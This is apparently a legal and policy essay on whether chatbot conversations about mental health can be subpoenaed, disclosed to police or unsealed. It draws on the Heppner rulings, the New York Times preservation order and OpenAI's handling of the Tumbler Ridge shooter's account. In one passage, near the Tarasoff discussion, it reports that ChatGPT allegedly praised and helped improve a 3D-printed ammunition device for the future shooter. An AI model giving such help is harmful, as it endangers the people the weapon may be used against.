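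The need for money justifies showing ads, but not every way of choosing them. OpenAI can also earn revenue by showing a luggage ad under a question about luggage, which doesn't require using the user's memories. Free users can avoid ads, but only by accepting fewer messages and losing some features. That loss is much greater for someone who talks to ChatGPT every night because they have nobody else than for someone who uses it for recipes.

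## Therapy messages and chatbot logs in civil lawsuits

Jennifer Kamrass, a nurse practitioner, lost her job with the hospital group AdventHealth in 2021, when she was nearly nine months pregnant. She began using Talkspace, an AdventHealth staff benefit that lets people exchange messages with a human therapist. She wrote to her psychologist about her marriage, finances and self-esteem. In the following months, she brought a pregnancy discrimination claim against AdventHealth. The company's lawyers subpoenaed her Talkspace records and obtained the messages, according to Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace Therapy App Sessions Exposed in Court*.

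A federal judge found Kamrass's claim insufficiently supported and ruled for AdventHealth, which said it had closed a facility for financial reasons. One of her lawyers told Proof News that AdventHealth had used the messages against her, but it is unclear whether they affected the ruling.

Talkspace's chief legal officer later said that the company had not produced the transcripts and that only Kamrass could have disclosed them, which would mean AdventHealth got them through her. In discovery, plaintiffs generally have to hand over relevant records they can get themselves, so Talkspace could not have helped Kamrass by refusing every request from outsiders.

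### The therapist privilege and how patients lose it

HIPAA offers little protection because it binds the provider, not the patient, and lets providers release records under a court order. The main protection is privilege, a rule that keeps certain confidential communications out of evidence. The US Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapist privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, had about 50 counselling sessions with a licensed social worker after she shot and killed a man. The man's family sued and demanded the social worker's notes. The Court held that federal courts cannot compel disclosure of confidential communications between a patient and a licensed psychotherapist, including a licensed social worker, in the course of diagnosis or treatment.

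Robbins points out in *Against an AI Privilege* that the Court relied on evidence that nearly every state already had a psychotherapist-patient privilege and that clinicians agreed treatment depends on confidentiality. The Court also refused to let trial judges weigh privacy against the need for evidence in each case, because patients would then not know in advance whether their words would be protected.

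Patients can still lose the privilege by putting their mental state at issue in a lawsuit. Someone who claims damages for depression should not be able to hide records showing that it began years earlier. Vanessa Bryant, for example, sued Los Angeles County over its employees' conduct after the helicopter crash that killed her husband and daughter. According to LexBlog, the county might use her mental health records to argue that the crash itself had caused her distress. The Texas Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning, holding that privilege did not prevent discovery of relevant treatment records in a case where the plaintiff relied on expert testimony to prove mental anguish and the defendant blamed other causes.

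Federal courts have no single test for waiver (Foster, 2024, *Degrees of privacy in federal court*). Some judges treat any claim for emotional distress as a waiver. Others find one only if the plaintiff relies on the therapy itself, for instance by calling the therapist as a witness. Many take a middle course and let plaintiffs keep the privilege if they claim only the distress anybody might feel after losing a job, not a diagnosed condition.

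Kamrass's therapist had agreed to testify for her, which could count as a waiver even on the narrow view. Berman, in *Privilege Waiver by*, describes a similar employment case from 2024, *Faulkenberry v. Austin*, in which the court held that the plaintiff had waived privilege by naming her therapist as an expert witness on her emotional distress. She also lost protection for conversations with her lawyer that she had recounted in therapy. Such a waiver probably explains what happened to Kamrass, although Proof News does not report whether a judge ruled on privilege in her case.

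A waiver also exposes more when the therapy takes place in writing. If Kamrass had seen a therapist in person, AdventHealth might have received only a few sentences of notes about each session. Talkspace stores the whole exchange, and Kamrass's therapist was shocked to learn how much the lawyers had. Chatbot logs are just as complete, and privilege may not protect them at all.

### Heppner and the work-product rulings

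Courts have come closest to this question in disputes about legal advice. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), the defendant was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of an investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defences, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents from his home. Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers made for legal advice.

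Judge Rakoff rejected the privilege claim for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer, and he adopted Robbins's view that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". Second, the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Third, Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, since his lawyers had not told him to use it and Claude states that it cannot give such advice. Rakoff found the third reason less clear-cut than the other two.

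Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for litigation. Rakoff held that the doctrine did not apply because Heppner's lawyers had neither made the documents nor asked for them. Roth and Wexler argue in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that this was a mistake, because the federal rules expressly protect material that the parties prepare themselves. Most other courts have been more willing to protect such material. The table summarises rulings from 2026 described in a tracker by the law firm Crowell (2026), an article by the law firm Foley, and The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

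| Case and court | Who used the chatbot | Did the work-product doctrine protect the material? |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court in Michigan, 10 February | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes |
| *Heppner*, federal court in New York, 17 February | A criminal defendant with lawyers | No |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado, 30 March | A party without a lawyer | Yes, but not the name of the AI tool |
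| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, 3 June | A non-lawyer on the plaintiff's side | Mostly, but the plaintiff had to hand over some pages and any discovery material it had given ChatGPT |
| *Alpha Tech Lending v. Recchio*, New York state court, 4 June | A defendant without a lawyer | Yes; the judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI, and the plaintiffs said they would appeal |
| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, federal court in Florida, 21 October | A defendant | Only for documents that the defendant can show were preparation for litigation |

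The Michigan judge said in *Warner* that people lose work-product protection only if they disclose the material to an opponent or make it likely that an opponent will get it. He reasoned that typing it into ChatGPT does neither, because AI programs "are tools, not persons". According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product*, he added that hardly anyone who drafts with modern software would have protection if uploading a document were enough to lose it.

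### What these rulings mean for talk about mental health

The work-product rulings will rarely help someone who confides in a chatbot. A person who types "I haven't slept in a week and I cry on my commute" is not preparing for litigation, so that conversation would not be protected. If the same person later sues an employer and asks ChatGPT to help describe that distress for the court, the later conversation could be protected work product.

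The therapist privilege would protect the first conversation only if a court extended it to chatbots. No court appears to have ruled on that. Rakoff's reasoning suggests that most would refuse, because a chatbot is not a licensed psychotherapist, just as it is not a lawyer. His other two reasons would apply less strongly to a therapy app that promises confidentiality and presents itself as treatment than they did to Claude. But the app's user would still be talking to software, and *Jaffee* protects conversations with licensed professionals.

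Chatbot conversations are most likely to be protected when a therapist uses the chatbot as part of treatment. Rakoff suggested that Claude might have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it. Talkspace has been developing a "therapy companion" chatbot, which its chief executive presents as an extension of its clinicians' work. If a therapist assigned exercises with such a chatbot between sessions, the patient could argue that the chatbot was the therapist's agent.

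Patients might also use an ordinary chatbot on their own initiative to prepare for therapy. Roth and Wexler argue that it doesn't matter for attorney-client privilege whether the lawyer or the client brings in outside help, so long as the help is necessary for the legal service. The standard example is an interpreter. A patient who finds it too painful to speak about an assault might similarly use a chatbot to put it into words for the therapist. But courts have often required such help to be nearly indispensable, and few patients could show that.

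Using a chatbot could even waive an existing privilege. Rakoff held that if Heppner had typed his lawyers' advice into Claude, he had waived privilege in it, as if he had told any other outsider. By the same reasoning, a patient who pastes notes from a therapy session into ChatGPT and asks what the therapist meant might lose protection for what was said in the session. *Warner* would not help this patient much because it concerned work product, which loses its protection only when an opponent is likely to get it. Therapist privilege requires confidentiality, which telling almost any outsider can destroy.

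### How often chatbot logs reach court

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* explains that a litigant can seek a chatbot log from the user, the chatbot company or both. The user is usually the easier source. Federal rules let each side demand any relevant, unprivileged material that is proportionate to the needs of the case. Once people expect to sue, they have to keep such material, and a judge can penalise them for deleting it.

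The Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over the two years to August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The count includes criminal cases, where police often find the conversations on a suspect's phone. The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence lawyers collect never becomes public.

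A teenager identified in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their platforms had contributed to social media addiction and mental health problems. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In October 2024 he had told the chatbot that his father expected him to get a million-dollar settlement. His father had wondered what would make him happy if the settlement didn't, and the boy asked ChatGPT what he meant. A defence lawyer could use this message to suggest that the family was suing for money, while a psychologist might notice that the boy was unhappy and that his father knew it.

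R.K.C. settled with three of the companies and dropped his case against Meta. His lawyers said that they worried about putting him through a long trial and that the ChatGPT messages had not affected the outcome. One of the lawyers, Mike Morgan, told the Post that a 15-year-old may type things into a chatbot that he would not tell a therapist, without realising that they could end up in a defence expert's report.

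R.K.C. had put his own mental health at issue, so he might have lost the privilege for a therapist's records too. But he could have disputed how far the waiver went, and a judge might have protected sessions unrelated to social media. He could object to handing over his ChatGPT history only on the grounds that messages were irrelevant or the request was excessive, and the relevance objection is weak when the claim concerns a teenager's whole state of mind.

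Getting a log from the company can be harder. The Stored Communications Act limits when certain electronic service providers may disclose users' communications, and it contains no exception for an ordinary civil subpoena. It is uncertain whether the Act covers chatbot companies. OpenAI could count as a provider that carries and stores messages, as an email company does, or as the recipient of those messages. The judge in *Recchio* did not need to settle this question because the work-product doctrine already protected the logs.

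### The New York Times's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit can also affect the chat logs of people who have nothing to do with it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement over the use of its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued a preservation order, which requires a company to keep records it would otherwise delete. Lubbe and Epstein (2025), in *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy, but the Conversations Lack Privacy*, report that the order required OpenAI to retain users' ChatGPT queries despite its own privacy policies. Someone who deleted a conversation about suicidal thoughts in June 2025 could no longer rely on OpenAI's promise to remove it within 30 days.

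OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, though it had to keep the logs it had already saved for the case. By then the newspaper and other plaintiffs were also asking to see logs. In November, a judge ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, according to Tech Policy Press' *When Conversations With AI Become Evidence*. OpenAI objected, but the court upheld the order on 5 January 2026, the National Law Review reports. No later decision appears to have reversed it.

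OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so the sample is at most about 0.1% of them, but that is still enough to contain a great deal about mental health. If signs of suicidal thoughts or intent were as common in the sample as in OpenAI's count of all messages (0.05%), about 10,000 of the conversations would contain them. The plaintiffs' lawyers are looking for copied journalism and have no reason to study users' mental health, but they may have to read some of these conversations in their search.

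The January decision also makes it harder for users to object in other cases. Rakoff cited it in *Heppner* for the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to a chatbot and that the company keeps in the normal course of business. Kamrass chose to sue and could have kept her messages private by dropping her claim, whereas most people in the sample had no connection with the newspaper's case and no practical way to object. They had chosen to tell ChatGPT something, not to tell a newspaper's lawyers. Removing names considerably reduces the harm to them but doesn't eliminate it.

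### Could a litigant demand the company's risk score?

R.K.C.'s opponents could read his messages and argue about what they meant. If OpenAI's system had stored a flag of "possible suicidal intent", they could have cited that conclusion directly. If the flag had been "none", they could have argued that even OpenAI's system had detected nothing wrong.

No court appears to have decided whether a litigant can demand a chatbot company's flags, but discovery rules do not exempt a record because software produced it. Flags would be easiest to get in a suit against the company. A woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had fed a man's delusions and helped him stalk her. A judge ordered the company to give her lawyers copies of his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Her lawyers could reasonably ask for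 any flags on his account too, because these would help show what OpenAI knew and when.

For that purpose, a flag does not have to be correct. If the system labelled the man dangerous and nobody acted, the label is evidence that OpenAI had a warning. Accuracy would matter a great deal if an employer wanted to use a flag to prove that a former employee was depressed. Since most flags for a rare condition can be false, a judge should hesitate to let a jury hear such evidence. The employer's lawyers might still obtain the flag, because federal rules allow discovery of material that would not be admissible at trial.

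The Stored Communications Act might protect a company's flag on a message, such as one for suicidal intent, less than the message itself. The Act lets providers give private litigants other records about a customer, but it restricts disclosure of the contents of communications much more strictly. A flag could count as one of those other records because the company created it. But the Act defines contents to include information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and a flag for suicidal intent describes what a message means. Treating the flag as contents seems the better reading, since otherwise a litigant who could not get the messages could get a summary of their most sensitive part.

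Laws that let people see inferences about themselves could also help their opponents in lawsuits obtain those inferences. In many federal courts, litigants must produce material they have a legal right to obtain, even if they don't already have it. An employer might therefore ask a judge to make a Washington plaintiff request the flags from OpenAI under the My Health My Data Act and hand them over. The plaintiff could object that this uses a privacy right against the person it is meant to protect, but the employer would have a serious argument under the discovery rules.

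A company could also object that its scores reveal trade secrets, though judges usually deal with this by limiting who may see the material. It could also show that it deleted the flag before anyone expected a lawsuit. Discovery covers existing records, so a company would not normally have to rerun its classifier on old messages to produce a new score. The opponent could instead hire an expert to run another model on the logs. That analysis could be challenged at trial, but the option of doing it means that protecting the flag achieves little if the opponent has the conversation.

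### The proposal for an AI privilege

On 5 June 2025, about three weeks after the preservation order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that society might need an "AI privilege". In a post quoted by Roth and Wexler, he wrote that using an AI should be "like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". Supporters of such a privilege usually favour a narrower rule for conversations in which people seek legal, spiritual or quasi-therapeutic help.

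The main argument for a privilege covering chatbot conversations is candour. *Jaffee* protects therapy because people will not speak openly if their words may come out in court, and the same fear could stop them from telling a chatbot about an eating disorder or an assault. Many people turn to chatbots because they cannot afford therapy or are ashamed to seek it, and under the present rules they do not get the privilege that a psychologist's patients have.

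Robbins accepts that this is a real concern but denies that it justifies a privilege. Robbins argues that the gain in candour is speculative, since people already disclose sensitive things to services without a privilege, and that chatbots have nothing like the clinical consensus behind *Jaffee*. But users may speak freely because they wrongly believe that their chats are private, and they could become more careful as they hear about cases like R.K.C.'s. A court would still want evidence of that before it kept relevant facts from a jury.

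Robbins also objects that a therapist owes the patient duties and can lose a licence for breaking them, while a chatbot has no duties and its maker can rewrite its privacy policy. Courts would have to sort mixed conversations by purpose, deciding whether a message in a chat about recipes was a request for therapy. People might run damaging documents through a chatbot to hide them. A private diary may contain the same words, and it has no privilege either. A supporter could answer that a chatbot, unlike a diary, asks questions and encourages its user to go on, but this is arguably more a reason to restrict what the company does with the answers than to keep them out of court.

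His most important objection is that a privilege would mainly protect companies. If conversations were secret, families and regulators would find it harder to prove that a chatbot had encouraged a suicide. Companies could advertise a chatbot as a "confidential therapist" while hiding how it behaved.

The seriousness of this problem would depend on who held the privilege. The therapist privilege belongs to the patient, who can waive it, and after the patient's death a representative usually can too. A chatbot privilege on that model would not let OpenAI withhold a user's conversations from the user's family if they represented the estate. But the woman in San Francisco needed the logs of a man who had good reason to refuse a waiver, and a regulator looking for a pattern would need the conversations of thousands of users, too many to ask individually. In such cases, OpenAI could protect itself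 by invoking its users' privacy.

A privilege would also do nothing about much of the exposure, because it governs only what courts can compel and admit. Contractors could still read the conversation, and the company could still use it to choose advertisements, unless another law prevented it.

Robbins therefore prefers confidentiality laws for settings such as crisis support and mental health self-help. These laws would limit how long companies keep conversations and how else they use them, require independent audits, and allow disclosure only under a judge's supervision. Regulators would treat a false claim that a chatbot is "privileged" as deception. In lawsuits, judges would continue to read disputed material privately, black out irrelevant passages and restrict who may see the rest.

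These tools would have helped R.K.C., whose opponents did not need his whole history to investigate the effects of social media. But they leave a judge to decide what to protect, perhaps years after the conversation. The Supreme Court rejected that approach for therapy because patients have to decide what to say before they know what a judge will protect. Short retention periods address this problem better, since a company cannot hand over a conversation it no longer has, but they also remove evidence that a harmed user might need.

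## The Tumbler Ridge logs: disclosure to police and to the public

A chatbot company can give a conversation to the police on its own initiative if it infers from what a user writes that somebody is in danger. In June 2025, OpenAI considered giving a user's conversations to the police and decided against it. Eight months later, that user carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

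### From a banned account to the lawsuits

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, its threshold for a referral. Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some employees saw possible warnings of real violence and urged the company's leaders to notify the police.

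On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI discovered her second ChatGPT account only after the police released her name. Its system for detecting banned users who return had missed the account.

Survivors, witnesses, victims' families and the province are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. By early September, OpenAI faced 30 new suits over the shooting, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss later that month. The court does not appear to have ruled on them.

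### What OpenAI changed and what Canada asked for

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

The change makes OpenAI's test depend more on inference. Looking for a target, a weapon and a date mostly meant checking what the user had said. Reviewers who may report someone without those details have to judge the person's intentions, which is much harder to do from a transcript.

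Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the new criteria took effect, but OpenAI did not answer. O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so the criteria may have been in force before the shooting. If they were, OpenAI had a rule under which it would have reported the account, but did not apply it to accounts it had already banned.

Canadian ministers wanted faster and more reliable warnings. Justice Minister Sean Fraser told reporters the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not make them very quickly, according to Daily Sabah's *Canada warns OpenAI to boost safety or face gov't action*. At the ministers' request, OpenAI promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also agreed to review older flagged cases and include Canadian experts on privacy, mental health and law enforcement in safety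 decisions, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI Faces Pressure After Canadian Shooting* (2026).

CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, reports that the discussions covered a protocol under which Canadian experts could assess flagged conversations. These experts might make better decisions because they would know the local police and health services, but the protocol would also let more strangers read what people write in distress. CIPPIC argues that voluntary promises are not enough, partly because OpenAI had not explained how it would keep them. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged ministers to cover chatbots in planned online harms legislation.

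On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is about one for every five million weekly users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say which countries received the referrals or how many led to charges. It promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but did not commit to publishing any of these numbers. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), the company is also enabling ChatGPT to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, and may pause an account after several such conversations.

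### When a government asks for data

OpenAI initiates referrals. Governments can also request data from the company under a separate policy, in force since 1 January (OpenAI, 2026). The table combines the rules for these requests with those for cases that OpenAI detects itself.

| Situation | Whom OpenAI may tell | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI detects a threat to others | Police | An imminent and credible risk |
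| OpenAI detects a risk of self-harm in an adult | A trusted contact, if the user has named one | Reviewers agree that the concern may be serious |
| OpenAI detects a risk of self-harm in a teenager | A parent with a linked account | Possible signs of acute distress |
| US authorities demand a conversation | Those authorities | A warrant or equivalent |
| US authorities demand other account data | Those authorities | A subpoena, court order or warrant |
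| Authorities report an emergency | Those authorities | A good-faith belief that the data are necessary to prevent death or serious injury |

Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland deal with OpenAI's Irish company, which requires an order authorised by an Irish judge before disclosing their data. Authorities elsewhere usually have to send their request through their own government to the Irish or American government. If US authorities ask, OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days to give them time to get a warrant, and for another 90 days if they renew the request.

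The policy does not specify whether a flag counts as part of a conversation or as other account data. If OpenAI classified a flag such as "possible suicidal intent" as other account data, American police could get it with a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval, but would need a warrant for the message that prompted it.

OpenAI promises to notify users before it answers a government demand, unless notice would be illegal, dangerous or counterproductive. The promise does not clearly cover referrals to the police, which OpenAI makes without a government demand. A user whom OpenAI reports by mistake might therefore never find out, particularly if the police take no action.

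### Danger to others and danger to oneself

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police. That still seems to be the rule, at least for adults. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) mentions notifying the police only about harm to others. For people in distress, it lists crisis services, alerts to parents and the trusted contact feature.

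The rule for teenagers is less clear. Altman wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI would contact the authorities if a user under 18 was suicidal and in imminent danger and the company could not reach the parents. The April statement does not mention this step.

Even for adults, the rule covers only what OpenAI does unprompted. OpenAI's emergency exception for government requests applies to danger to "a person", which includes the user. If a man disappeared and his family feared suicide, the police could ask OpenAI for his recent conversations without a warrant, as long as they explained why there was no time to get one. OpenAI could then hand over a conversation it would not have volunteered.

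There is a reasonable case for treating a danger to others differently from a risk of suicide. A possible murder victim has no say in what the user does, while a suicidal user may still accept help, and sending armed police can make things worse. But the two dangers can occur together, as they did in Tumbler Ridge. A detector that assigns each conversation to only one category may give just a crisis line number to a user who is a danger to everyone in the house, including themselves.

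### The therapist's duty to protect

American law has a rule for therapists in this position. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, then released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

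In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Reasonable care may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. People do not normally have a legal duty to control someone else's behaviour or warn potential victims, but the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient.

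OpenAI does not have a therapist's relationship with its users. A therapist can ask what a patient meant by a remark, notice how he says it and see him again the next week, and has professional standards for judging danger. OpenAI's reviewer reads the transcript of a user they will never meet. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

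However, some users confide more in ChatGPT than they would in a therapist, and OpenAI's trained staff judge whether users are dangerous, with help from mental health experts. Because OpenAI has taken on this task, it arguably must use reasonable care. Courts sometimes hold people liable for carelessly performing a protective service they were free not to offer, but usually only if the carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on the service. Either would be hard to show for people in Tumbler Ridge who did not know that OpenAI had reviewed the account. A broad duty could also encourage companies to stop reviewing conversations for signs of danger.

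California's legislature later limited the therapist's liability to cases in which the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Under that standard, OpenAI's liability would depend on whether the June 2025 logs referred to identifiable people. OpenAI's new referral criteria are broader than the statute because they cover users who never mention a target.

A duty like the one in *Tarasoff* therefore fits reasonably well when a trained reviewer has read a conversation and concluded that a particular person is in danger, but badly when only a classifier has processed it. Halsband and Heinrichs made a similar distinction between reporting an emergency and searching for one.

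The rule is also of little use in cases of suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend it to a psychiatrist who had not told a young woman's parents that she was suicidal, though the court accepted that he owed her proper care.

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may be able to win without relying on *Tarasoff*. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported that Van Rootselaar made an ammunition device with a 3D printer, and that ChatGPT called it "super cute" and advised her on improving it. If the report is accurate, a court could find that OpenAI contributed to the harm through ChatGPT's replies, without deciding whether the company should have alerted anyone.

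### Missed threats and needless reports

The Tumbler Ridge attack is a reason, though not a conclusive one, for OpenAI to report far more people. Eight people died, and a police visit in June 2025 might have prevented the attack, although nobody can know what officers would have found eight months earlier.

Planned killings are even rarer than suicide risk, so false flags are a bigger problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a billion users are planning to kill someone, and that OpenAI's whole process, including human review, catches 80 of them. If it wrongly reports just one in 100,000 of the other users, it will make about 10,000 mistaken reports, and fewer than 1% of all its reports will be correct. For half to be correct, it could wrongly report no more than one user in 12.5 million.

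Some of the mistakes would affect people with a recognised illness who pose little danger. In one form of obsessive-compulsive disorder, people have unwanted, horrifying thoughts of harming those they love. A new mother might type, "I keep picturing myself stabbing the baby and I can't make it stop." A clinician would ask whether the thought frightens her and whether she avoids the kitchen knives, because fear and avoidance would suggest obsession rather than intent. A reviewer who saw only her message might call the police, and the mother might then never mention the thoughts to anyone again.

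A justified report can also do harm if the police receive only part of the conversation. OpenAI cited a case in Brazil as evidence that referrals work. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and ordered to stay away from his son. He denies guilt and no verdict is known, so it is unclear whether the report prevented a murder or was a false alarm. His lawyer objects that OpenAI supplied the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. This gap is serious because, depending on what ChatGPT had said, a message such as "yes, do it at night" could be an order or an answer to a question about the next chapter of a story.

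There are options besides staying silent and lowering the threshold for reporting. The Gentle Light's *AI needs clearer standards and transparency, not more police reporting* summarises an opinion piece that favours consistent, public criteria. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the detector flagged the account and people reviewed it, so scanning more users would not have fixed the failure. Better judgement about accounts already under review might have, and would expose far fewer people than wider scanning. OpenAI could help outsiders assess that judgement by publishing how many users it bans for violent content, how many of them it reports, and what it learned from the old cases Altman agreed to review.

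### Judge Corley's order

By autumn, Van Rootselaar's conversations were in the court's files, and OpenAI and Altman asked to keep them sealed. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court for northern California refused their request and ordered the logs released on 8 December. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her reasoning.

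Court files in the US are normally open, so a party that wants secrecy must give specific, compelling reasons that outweigh the public's interest in access. Corley held that OpenAI had not met this burden. She considered a "blanket" request particularly inappropriate because the press had already published many of the messages. She allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of conversations about making explosives and other weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to discuss how to file the redacted material under seal.

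She rejected the plaintiffs' own request to black out possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" were a central issue in the cases. The user's mental health was therefore a reason for publishing the logs. That makes sense in a case about how a chatbot treats a troubled teenager, since the public can't judge the replies without knowing what information OpenAI's system had.

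OpenAI also relied on the police investigation and on British Columbia's privacy law. Corley answered that the police had not asked for sealing, that the province opposed it, and that no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the month or more since the request. The last point is less convincing than the others, because Van Rootselaar and her mother are dead, and a friend she mentioned in a chat may not know that the logs mention them. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that the judge did let the parties withhold some names for safety reasons.

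OpenAI's remaining argument relied on the Stored Communications Act. Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act "applies to ChatGPT". This leaves open whether the Act applies, and OpenAI in another case, or another company with a better argument, could still persuade a court that it does. Lee, a Canadian defence lawyer, overstates the decision when he writes that a company can disclose chats at its "sole discretion".

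### If the Stored Communications Act does not cover chatbots

Congress passed the Act in 1986, and it covers two kinds of provider. One is an "electronic communication service", which lets its users send and receive messages. ChatGPT literally does this, but a user's messages normally go only to OpenAI, and courts have often held that a business that merely receives its customers' messages is not such a service.

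A "remote computing service" stores or processes data for the public, which describes ChatGPT fairly well. But the Act protects the data only if the provider holds them solely to store or process them for the customer, and has no authority to access them to provide any other service. OpenAI may train models on conversations if the user's settings allow it, and it uses conversations to choose ads. A court could decide that these uses take the conversations outside the Act, and people would then lose protection against the police because of what OpenAI does for its own benefit. A hospital whose contract forbids training and advertising would have a better claim to the Act's protection than someone on the free plan.

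If the Act does not apply, no federal statute would stop OpenAI from giving a conversation to the police without a warrant or an emergency, or to a private litigant with a subpoena. OpenAI's policy of requiring a warrant would be a promise that the company could withdraw. Washington's My Health My Data Act would still generally require consent to share health data, the FTC could still act against broken promises, and the GDPR would still protect Europeans. A California statute would probably still require that state's own state and local police to get a warrant. A federal agent asking about a user in Ohio would face fewer obstacles, mainly the Constitution.

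### Warrants and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires the police to get a warrant before they search. But under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

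The Court set a limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court held that they needed one because these records reveal so much about a person's life and a phone generates them without any deliberate act by its owner.

Chat logs easily meet the first part of this reasoning. A location record might show weekly visits to a building where psychiatrists work, while a chat log may contain what the person would have told a psychiatrist there. The second part is harder for users to meet, because they type their messages deliberately. According to the National Law Review, the judge who upheld the order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the New York Times case stressed that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications". His ruling concerned civil discovery, but a prosecutor could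 use the same phrase.

Users can rely on *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court required a warrant for emails even though the provider could read them. A prosecutor would answer that an email company only carries messages to someone else, whereas OpenAI is the recipient, like the bank in *Miller*. The users' argument seems stronger for a long history of conversations, since the Court in *Carpenter* refused to apply the third-party doctrine mechanically to records that reveal so much. A stored flag should have at least as much protection, because a user who sends a message about crying on the commute has not chosen to send the conclusion "possible depression". The company creates the flag, but phone companies also created the records in *Carpenter*.

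None of this restricts a company that reports a user on its own initiative, because the Fourth Amendment binds only the government. That could change if a law forced companies to search conversations for threats, since defendants could argue that the companies were acting for the police. Congress avoided this problem in its law on child sexual abuse images, which requires providers to report what they find but not to search for it.

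Canadian users may be better protected. Lee explains that police there can order a company to preserve data without going to a judge, but they normally need a court order to obtain it. Canada's Supreme Court has recognised privacy interests in data that other people hold, including text messages on a recipient's phone and the identity behind an internet connection. Lee knows of no Canadian appeals court that has decided whether users have a similar interest in their chatbot conversations.

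American police can also begin with a place or a phrase and ask a company which users match it. In *Chatrie v. United States*, which reached the Supreme Court in 2026, police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia used a "geofence" warrant to get Google's data on 19 devices that had been within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery. They eventually learned the names linked to three of them. A panel of the appeals court had held that this was not a search, because Okello Chatrie had voluntarily let Google record his location.

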